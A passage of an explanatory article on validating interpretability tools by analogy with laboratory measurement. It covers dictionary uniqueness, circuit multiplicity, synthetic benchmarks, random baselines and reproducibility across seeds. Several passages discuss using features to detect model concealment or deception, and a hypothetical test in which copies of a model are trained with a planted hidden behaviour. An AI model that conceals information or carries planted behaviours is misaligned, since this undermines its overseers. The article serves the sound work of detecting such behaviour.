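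The rest of the model may still give a reason to prefer one dictionary. Suppose the next layer responds only when the second coordinate is greater than 1. Changing "politeness" in dictionary A then has no effect on that layer, but changing either feature of dictionary B can affect it. This is a good reason to prefer A, and it is based on the model's computations, which Apollo Research complained that dictionaries ignore. However, another part of the model might respond to the direction (0.6, 0.8), which would favour B. There might then be no answer to which dictionary is right, even though it would still be possible to say which direction each part responds to.

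### When a dictionary has only one solution

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive conditions under which the ambiguity disappears, adapting a classic theorem about dictionary learning. There are three main ones:

1. Every activation vector is an exact weighted sum of at most s directions from the dictionary.
2. Every combination of s features can occur.
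3. Any 2s of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

Two dictionaries that meet these conditions and account for the same distribution of activations can differ only in the order of their features and the scale of each feature.

The third condition involves 2s directions because it has to rule out two different descriptions of the same activation vector. If each description used at most s directions, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2s directions that equals zero, which is impossible if those directions are independent. The plane example meets the conditions when each sentence has one active feature. When sentences can have two, the third condition requires four independent directions, and a plane has only two.

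Squires and Ravikumar point out that the usual class of sparse autoencoders lacks this guarantee because it does not enforce the third condition. Researchers can check whether a finished dictionary meets that condition, but even if it does, the first condition holds only approximately because real dictionaries leave some reconstruction error. The theorem also assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution, while training uses a finite sample and can produce different dictionaries from different seeds.

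### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Circuits have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied it in networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and calculated each one's circuit error, the share of inputs on which it disagreed with the full network. Eighty-five circuits had an error of zero.

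Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The same neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 1.5. The researchers found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

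They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might implement it. Exclusive or can be computed in more than one way, since "A or B, but not both" gives the same answers as "A without B, or B without A". For each match, they overwrote the neurons and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

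These totals probably overstate the problem for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. But two different algorithms also passed the same causal test perfectly, which is harder to dismiss. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

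It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which is mildly encouraging because a language model has to fit many tasks into its layers. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

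They reply pragmatically to their own result, suggesting that if people want explanations in order to predict or control a model, it may not matter that several exist. This amounts to choosing the useful summary as the measurand. That would be enough for a researcher looking for hypotheses, but less adequate for a developer who wants to say that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because a different circuit that fits equally well might contain one.

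### Whether true features exist

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the most ambitious candidate for what a dictionary measures, a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones. They trained dictionaries of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

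One test of completeness was to insert features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improved. It did for many features. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features can be broken into smaller parts by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained about 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so they may leave out much of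 the Einstein feature.

Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a separate feature for each combination, so it activates only "blue square". The second is sparser, so training may favour it even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

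Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for true features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from atomic features, a few at a time, and that these occur in every combination. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer active features, and any exact dictionary with a smaller list must sometimes use at least twice as many active features. This doesn't prove that atomic features exist, so they also derive predictions and test them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

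One prediction was that many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Another prediction was that broad features that disappear as a dictionary grows should eventually reappear. In the dictionary with 512 features, one feature for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". At 2,048 features, the "a" feature was active on only 24%, because a separate "ab" feature was active on most of them instead. At 131,072 features, the figure for the "a" feature was 95%, and the dictionary also had an "ab" feature.

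On this theory, "Einstein" and "blue square" could be mixtures that a dictionary learns when it has too few features or is allowed to use too few at once. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries used an average of roughly 35 to 44 features at once at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 in their smaller dictionaries to 128 in the largest. The results may therefore not conflict, but nobody can be sure until someone repeats the tests on the internal activations of a chat model, which Peng and colleagues name as a next step.

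Their theory also has a revealing exception. Features don't occur in every combination when one implies another: a text about jazz is always about music. Suppose a text has activations of 3 for "music" and 2 for "jazz". A different dictionary could take half of the music direction out of the jazz direction and make up for it elsewhere:

3 × music + 2 × jazz = 4 × music + 2 × (jazz − 0.5 × music)

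The two sides are equal, both use two features, and each feature is active on the same texts in both dictionaries. So there is a definite answer to whether the "music" feature is active, but not to whether its activation is 3 or 4.

This suggests that whether a common feature is on or off may not depend on the choice of dictionary, even where its exact activation does. The case is weaker for rare features, because Peng and colleagues' guarantee covers only the features that occur most often in the training data, and concealment is unlikely to be one of them.

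### Measuring before the concept is settled

The history of the thermometer suggests that researchers don't have to settle what a dictionary or circuit measures before they try to improve these instruments. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how people built good thermometers long before they had a satisfactory definition of temperature.

Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on a tube of liquid and divided the space between them evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way showed 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol showed about 44 and one filled with water about 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, the makers would have needed to know the temperature already.

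In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them to different densities. This was a good reason to stop relying on mercury for precise work, though it didn't prove that air thermometers were right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then developed a definition of temperature based on the theory of heat, which physicists used to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect standard and use it to build a better one, which they may then use to correct the first.

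*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) proposes a test for machine learning much like Regnault's. A learned measurement is stable if different acceptable versions of the model agree about the same observations. Žliobaitė trained two simple models to infer temperature from different but overlapping sets of air-quality sensors, then tested them on data from a later period. The models had similar average errors, calibration and robustness to noise, but they were not interchangeable, because the gap between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature.

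Žliobaitė concludes that such a measurement is not well defined. That seems too strong for this example, because the data include the actual temperature, and a chemist would say that the models have different biases. But researchers have no true values for a dictionary feature, and disagreement between dictionaries may be the first sign that something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the dictionaries are right, since two dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty could both learn "blue square".

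Regnault also had advantages that interpretability researchers lack. Water freezes at nearly the same temperature everywhere, which gave him a fixed reference point, and anyone can feel that boiling water is hotter than ice. Researchers have no comparable reference point for deception.

Psychologists are in a more similar position, because no laboratory can supply a reference sample of anxiety or intelligence. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the trait it claims to. Mechanistic Validity, a website that applies ideas about measurement to interpretability, summarises Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 answer, which is that a construct is justified by its lawful relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. The site's best example from language models is the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a repeated sequence.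 Researchers can check its pattern of attention, the earlier component it depends on, its effect on behaviour, and a sudden change during training when such heads form, and each check could fail independently of the others.

Few dictionary features have that much support. *Case Study*, from the same website, notes that it is circular to confirm a label with the texts that suggested it. The label "concealment" would be more credible if the feature's activation rose when the model hid something without being told to, stayed low on spy novels, and agreed with a separately trained classifier. These tests would rule out many wrong labels, but more than one dictionary might still pass them.

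### Which kind of assay a feature activation is

Drug researchers deal with doubts about a measurand by limiting the claims that people may make. *Fit-for-purpose biomarker method validation for application in clinical trials of anticancer drugs* (Cummings, Raynaud and colleagues, 2010) describes five classes of biomarker assay, which differ mainly in whether the laboratory has a standard to calibrate against.

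| Class | Basis of the reading | Example | Main claims that a laboratory can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive quantitative | Calibration against a fully characterised standard that represents the biomarker | Mass spectrometry | Accuracy, bias, precision, sensitivity, specificity, range |
| Relative quantitative | Calibration against a standard that only partly represents it | Antibody test for a protein | Bias, precision, sensitivity, specificity, range |
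| Quasi-quantitative | A continuous number with no calibration standard | Test for DNA fragments from dying cells | Precision, sensitivity, specificity, range |
| Qualitative, ordinal | A score on a scale with a few steps | Staining of a tissue sample | Sensitivity, specificity |
| Qualitative, nominal | Yes or no | Presence of a gene product | Sensitivity, specificity |

Accuracy here means total error, the combination of bias and scatter. A laboratory can't establish accuracy for a relative quantitative assay because the protein in the assay's standard may behave differently from the protein in a patient's blood.

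Although Cummings and colleagues were not writing about neural networks, a feature activation fits best in the quasi-quantitative class. It is a continuous number, but nobody has a sample known to contain 4.0 units of "concealing information from the user". If the measurand is the encoder's output, the reading is always correct, because the encoder defines the activation exactly. But the reading then describes only the dictionary, and a safety team wants to know about the model.

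Researchers can therefore say how well repeated readings agree, which texts the feature responds to or misses, and over what range it works. They can't say that an activation of 4.2 is accurate to within 5% or biased upwards by 0.2. They also can't say that a text with an activation of 4 is twice as deceptive as one with an activation of 2.

If a developer uses the activation only to flag conversations above a threshold, the assay becomes nominal, and the relevant figures are the rates of missed cases and false alarms. This claims less, but it avoids the problem with "music" and "jazz", where only the on-or-off answer was the same in both dictionaries. For new yes-or-no diagnostic tests, Cummings and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 50 positive and 50 negative samples, run over 10 to 20 days.

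The causal effect of a component belongs in a higher class if the researchers state the procedure and the inputs. They can then calculate the effect over all the inputs and use it as a reference value to measure the error of a faster estimate from a hundred inputs. The result would be accurate only for the effect as defined by that procedure, just as a creatine kinase reading is accurate only for the enzyme activity defined by its assay.

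An assay can also move up a class when someone makes a better standard. Researchers can build a model with features they chose and test whether a dictionary recovers them. Like the standard in a relative quantitative assay, this model would be an imperfect substitute, in this case for a model that learned its own features, but it would let researchers measure bias.

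## Accuracy: testing tools against known answers

Measuring bias requires already knowing the right answer. Laboratories get known answers in several ways, and most of these methods have a rough equivalent in interpretability.

### How a laboratory estimates bias

The simplest way is to buy a certified reference material, a sample whose certificate states how much of a substance it contains and how uncertain that figure is. If the certificate for the 5.0 mmol/L glucose sample in the earlier example gave an uncertainty of 0.1, the first meter's bias of +0.3 would be too large to be explained by uncertainty in the certified value.

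If nobody sells a suitable material, the laboratory can create a known difference itself. In a spike-and-recovery test, an analyst splits a sample in two, adds a known amount of the substance to one half and measures both:

recovery = (reading with the addition − reading without it) / amount added

If the reading is 4.8 without the added 2.0 and 6.6 with it, the recovery is 90%. The test can't detect a constant bias like the first meter's, because the bias cancels in the subtraction and leaves the recovery at 100%.

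The laboratory can also measure patients' samples with both its own method and a slower one that it trusts more. This tests the method on real blood, including the fats, drugs and proteins that a clean reference material may lack.

### When the body already makes the substance

An analyst developing a drug assay can use blood from people who have never taken the drug as a blank, add known amounts of the drug to it, and compare the assay's readings with those amounts.

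This doesn't work for most biomarkers, because everyone's blood already contains some of the substance being measured. Piccoli and Sauer (2019), in *Scientific and Regulatory Considerations for the Analytical Validation of Assays*, explain that a biomarker assay typically measures a rise or fall in a level that also fluctuates with illness, treatment and environment. They also complain of an "omnipresent scourge of inadequate reference standards", and they ask laboratories to consider only relative accuracy.

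When analysts have no blank, they often calibrate the assay in a substitute fluid, such as a salt solution or serum stripped of the substance. They then have to show that the assay responds to a patient's blood as it does to the substitute. One way is a parallelism test, in which the analyst dilutes a patient's sample in steps and multiplies each reading by the dilution factor. If the undiluted sample reads 80, the sample should read about 40 at half strength and about 20 at quarter strength. Readings of 48 and 28 would correspond to 96 and 112 in the original sample, which suggests that something in the blood suppresses the signal, and does so less when diluted.

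The same check can expose the bias that a sparsity penalty causes in a dictionary. In the earlier example, the penalty lowered an activation of 2 to 1.95. An ideal encoder with that penalty subtracts 0.05 from every active feature, so it would output 0.95 at half strength and 0.45 at quarter strength. Multiplying these by 2 and 4 gives 1.90 and 1.80. The estimates fall as the activation is scaled down, which reveals the bias even if the true value of 2 is unknown.

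Testing interpretability tools on language models raises the same problem as testing biomarker measurements. Researchers have no working model that is known to be completely free of deception, so they have to use substitutes.

### Artificial activations with 16,384 known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations instead of a language model's. They generate the activations from a dictionary they created, train the autoencoders on them and check how much of the dictionary the autoencoders recover.

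1. They draw 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, then adjust them to reduce the overlap between them.
2. They give each feature a firing rate, the share of samples in which it is active. The rates are skewed, as word frequencies are in a language, and run from 40% down to 0.05%.
3. They arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent can't be active together. "Dog" would imply "animal" and exclude "bird".
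4. For each sample, they draw the set of active features, with some further correlations between them. About 34 are active on average.
5. They give each active feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5, and make it depend on the strength of its parent. The sum of the active directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant, is the artificial activation.

The autoencoders then train on 200 million of these samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of only 4,096 features because they think a real dictionary always has fewer features than the model it describes.

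The main score for the directions is the mean correlation coefficient. Despite the name, it uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. An algorithm pairs each learned feature with a different known one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

matching score = (1/n) Σ |cosine similarity of each pair|

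Suppose that there are three known features, "animal", "dog" and "weather", with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A dictionary learns three features with these similarities:

| Learned feature | Animal | Dog | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| B: (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C: (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B are both closest to "animal", but only one can be matched to it. Pairing A with "animal" and B with "dog" gives a total of 1.56, while the opposite pairing gives 1.08. The matching score uses the first pairing, so it is (0.96 + 0.60 + 1) / 3, or 0.85. If every learned feature were paired with its nearest match, the score would be 0.92, and it would be harder to notice that the dictionary has no good feature for "dog".

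Even a useless dictionary scores above zero on the benchmark. The known directions have an average similarity of about 0.15 to their nearest neighbour, so a dictionary of random directions would probably score about 0.15 too.

A second score, F1, measures whether a feature is active at the right times. It treats each learned feature as a detector for the known feature it most resembles, and combines precision (the share of its activations that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it catches):

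F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a known feature is active in 100 samples, and a learned feature is active in 120, including 90 of those 100. The learned feature has a precision of 75%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of 0.82.

The best design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains a series of nested dictionaries at once, reached a peak F1 of about 0.88 out of a perfect 1. Simple classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. The classifiers had the advantage of labels, but their success shows that the information was available. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores of 0.56 to 0.79 for how well trained dictionaries matched the directions on the same benchmark.

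One design, matching pursuit, would have looked like the best tool without the known answers because it gave the best reconstructions, but it did poorly on both scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while the features it learned got worse. It was apparently exploiting the overlap between directions.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features fired more often than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations in each sample,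 recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so at least that version of the task was possible. BatchTopK, a close relative, recovered only three of the 3,200 features in the same setting.

They also tried their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka did worst, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best. The two groups trained their dictionaries differently and calculated the match in slightly different ways. A good score on this benchmark should therefore count as evidence about a particular dictionary and its training, rather than about every dictionary of the same design.

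### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can test circuit-finding tools on a model built from a program they wrote. Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so the circuit is known from the start. However, most of the weights in such a model are zero, and it has no superposition.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore train a new transformer to copy the compiled one's internal computation. During training, they take a component's activation on one input and insert it while the model processes another. If the component belongs to the intended circuit, the output should change as the program specifies. If it doesn't, the output should not change. Without this second condition, components outside the circuit could contribute to the computation. The condition should also rule out many of the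 rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in their small networks, at least on the kinds of input used in training.

The collection has 86 models, 85 based on programs and one on a circuit that other researchers worked out by hand in GPT-2. To test a circuit-finding method, researchers have it rate every connection in a model and compare the ratings with the true circuit. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5.

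In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the known circuits of some models and used it to find the circuits in 16 other cases. Its median AUROC was 0.946. A second method, which they fitted separately to each case, reached 0.950.

A tool with scores this high could still produce a diagram in which far fewer than 95% of the connections are right. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections, of which 20 belong to the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.95, a true connection has, on average, 49 of the 980 false ones (5%) rated above it. A diagram of the 20 highest-rated connections could then be mostly wrong.

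Known circuits have also helped settle comparisons between methods. Gupta and colleagues found clear evidence that ACDC, which automatically prunes a network down to a circuit, outperforms a method that searches for important components. An earlier comparison was inconclusive.

However, these results provide little evidence about the accuracy of attribution graphs. The methods rate connections between whole attention heads and MLPs, while an attribution graph connects transcoder features. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their comparison.

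### Chess positions, planted behaviours and striped birds

A model trained on records of chess games provides another kind of known answer. The rules determine the position after every move, so researchers can check whether a feature is active exactly when, for example, there is a knight on f3, and measure the match with an F1 score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al.) cites a 2024 experiment in which sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights.

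The researchers know the state of the board but not how the model represents it. If a dictionary has no feature for a knight on f3, the dictionary may have missed a feature that the model uses, or the model may represent knights in some other way.

Tests with planted behaviours have a similar limit. They can show whether a tool helps to find a behaviour, but not whether it describes the mechanism correctly. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a model to recommend a particular airline whenever a user mentions a wedding, leaves ten other copies alone, and asks a team with an interpretability tool to find out which are which. The team's score would be the share of altered copies it catches and the share of unaltered copies it wrongly flags. Without the unaltered copies, a team that always reported a hidden behaviour would get full marks. The developer knows what the altered copies do and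 when, but not which internal parts make them do it, and so has no known answer for checking the tool's description of the mechanism.

A test closer to spike-and-recovery exists for image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) make pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one picture and striped in the other. They find the features that best match people's labels for "striped belly", then check whether at least one switches on when the stripes appear. If this happened in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and the features switched off in 20 others, the average response would be (700 − 20) / 1,000, or 0.68. The response to removing an attribute should be negative.

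Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less well to the changes. Laboratory tests can have a similar problem, where a reading follows a substance across many patients only because it responds to something else that rises and falls with the substance. Adding the substance to a sample shows whether the reading responds to the substance itself.

### Blanks that give high readings

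Researchers can make a blank either by replacing the model with one that has learned nothing or by keeping the model and disabling part of the tool.

Heap and colleagues took the first approach, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers of a similar size and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. Another language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder and tried to use it to identify which highlighted words had activated the feature.

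For the largest model, the explanations were about as accurate for the random weights as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider for smaller models. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of words, accuracy fell almost to chance.

A random network is a poor blank in one respect, because it still receives real text. Each word enters as its own fixed list of numbers, and the differences between these lists can survive many layers of random weights. A feature for the word "cat" may therefore correctly describe what the network contains. Biomarker tests have a similar problem when the fluid meant to be blank already contains some of the substance being measured.

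The features also differed in a way the explanation score did not capture. Most features in the random networks responded to one word or a few, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as features for abstract concepts would. A commenter on *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the result, reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but blamed it partly on the automated explanation method.

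Korznikov and colleagues took the second approach. They kept a trained language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and fixed part of the autoencoder at random values before training the rest. One version fixed the decoder's directions. Another let them move only while their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder's directions. The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12.

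| Dictionary | Variation reproduced | Classifying texts with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test checks, for example, whether changing some features switches the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French. The nearly fixed decoder also did well on explanations, averaging 0.88 accuracy compared with 0.90 for full training.

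No single random version matches fully trained autoencoders on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random versions match them seems too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs each, some of the differences that weren't statistically significant may be real too.

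The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 perpendicular to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which leaves plenty of room to learn. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and when they fixed the directions completely, it fell to roughly 0.55. The editing score therefore depends partly on what the decoder learns, but the decoder needs to learn very little to score well.

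Chanin later tested a stricter control, a dictionary with a random encoder and decoder whose threshold kept the usual number of features active. It scored well below a trained dictionary on all six benchmarks in the study. On editing, it scored 0.29, compared with 0.70 for the trained dictionary, but on one set of classification tasks it scored 0.74, compared with 0.86. Guessing would score 0.5 on those tasks, so someone who compared the random dictionary only with guessing could mistake it for a weak but working tool.

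Researchers can report a baseline score beside the tool's score, or subtract it. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a larger dictionary has more chances to match a label by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, proposes a formal test. Researchers would apply their method to many randomised networks and count how often it produces an explanation that fits as well as the one they found. If this happened in none of 99 random networks, the probability of getting such a fit by chance would be about 1%. That would make luck an unlikely explanation for the fit, but the label could still be wrong.

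### Whether the reference samples behave like real ones

Reference material can mislead a laboratory. Suppose two methods agree on every patient's blood, but on a bottle of processed serum certified at 5.0, one gives 5.0 and the other 5.6. The processing has changed the serum in a way that affects only the second method, which therefore appears to have a bias of 0.6. If the laboratory corrects for this apparent bias, all its patients' results from that method will be too low.

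Chemists call a reference material commutable if it behaves like real samples. To test this, they measure the material and a set of patient samples with two or more methods, then check whether the relationship between the methods' results is the same for the material as for the patient samples.

InterpBench comes nearest to a test of this kind. For 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues compared InterpBench models with compiled ones and with "natural" models trained on the same task in the ordinary way. They removed the parts that ACDC marked as unimportant, at a range of thresholds, and recorded each model's accuracy. The natural models' results correlated more closely with those of the InterpBench models than with those of the compiled ones. This is a good reason to prefer InterpBench to compiled models, but the natural models were also doing toy tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes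 continuing doubts about whether results from synthetic models carry over to naturally trained ones. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so nobody can yet make the most important comparison, between a tool's accuracy on synthetic models and its accuracy on real-world ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether results from artificial activations carry over to real language models. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from real models, including the gap between dictionaries and simple classifiers, and the strong results of Matryoshka autoencoders despite their poor reconstructions. But TopK, which far outperformed the other designs on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, did not stand out in the same way on Gemma. There, its partly random versions stayed competitive with the fully trained one, as they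 did for the other designs. The researchers attribute TopK's earlier success to the simplified setup. Their artificial data was probably not commutable, the chemist's term for a reference sample that behaves like real samples when measured.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a dictionary that fails on their benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model, because the benchmark's data satisfy the main assumption behind dictionaries, that every feature is a direction. This is persuasive if the artificial data are easier than real activations in every way that matters. The data are easier in that they contain none of the curves that worried Apollo Research. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their directions are as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If the real number is much lower, a dictionary could fail the benchmark and still work on the model.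 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings, and that real networks may contain things nobody has thought to simulate.

Planted behaviours raise the same doubt, because they may be easier to detect than natural ones. When an analyst adds a substance to blood, it may float freely, while the patient's own supply is partly bound to proteins and harder to detect. Similarly, a few thousand training examples of one odd behaviour might leave a much clearer trace in a model than a habit it picked up gradually. Developers could start to check this with a handful of natural cases confirmed by other means. If a dictionary and a simple classifier did equally well on those, but the dictionary did much better on the planted ones, the planted cases would make the dictionary look better than it is.

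## Precision: whether a second dictionary finds the same features

Researchers can measure a dictionary's precision without knowing the correct features by training a second dictionary on the same language model and comparing the two. If a feature for concealing information appears in one dictionary but not the other, a safety team would want to know, even if nobody can tell which dictionary is right.

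### Three ways to repeat the measurement

The simplest repetition is to run the same dictionary on the same text again, which corresponds to repeatability in a laboratory. A dictionary's encoder is a fixed formula, so it normally gives the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences. A BatchTopK dictionary can be an exception. During training it keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and if a researcher keeps using it that way, the activations for one token depend on the others in the batch. Because the fixed encoder normally ensures good repeatability, such repeatability is no evidence that the features are any good.

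Researchers can also train a new dictionary on the same data and settings, changing only the seed, which determines the random weights training starts from. The closest equivalent in chemistry is intermediate precision, where a single laboratory repeats its measurements on different days.

Another team would probably also change the training text, the number of features or the architecture. Comparing its dictionary with the first is closest to testing reproducibility between laboratories, but laboratories in such a test usually follow the same written procedure. A chemist might well call a switch from ReLU to TopK a comparison of two methods.

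Most of the evidence is about random seeds, but the training text also matters, since the refusal feature depended on chat-formatted data.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 9,041 in another. Researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Suppose that two invented dictionaries have three features each, with these similarities:

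| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

One-to-one matching, which SynthSAEBench also uses, pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.39. Best-match pairing lets features share a partner, so A2 and A3 both choose B2. The researcher then counts the pairs that reach a threshold:

| Threshold | Features of A found in B, one-to-one | Features of A found in B, best match |
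|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

So the same two dictionaries agree completely or on only a third of their features, depending on the pairing rule. The choice of rule seems to matter little on real dictionaries, though. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got almost identical sets of matched features.

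The usual threshold for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.035, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) generated automatic explanations for matched features and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair of explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. A threshold of 0.7 therefore looks reasonable for someone who wants to reuse a label, although it is still some way from identity.

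Features with similar directions can still activate differently. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared both directions and activations across seeds. For matching pursuit dictionaries of an image model, the matched features' directions had an average cosine of 0.69, but their activations had an average correlation of only 0.28. The correlation would matter more to a safety team that relies on the activations.

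### Why one study reports 30% and another 75%

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched features twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, which determines when a feature activates. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

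Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained with different random seeds on an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these orphan features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it would activate. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to word fragments. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary might never have learned that the model distinguishes such citations.

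Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They took the features of one dictionary and calculated how often each came back:

reappearance rate = number of other dictionaries with a matching feature / 95

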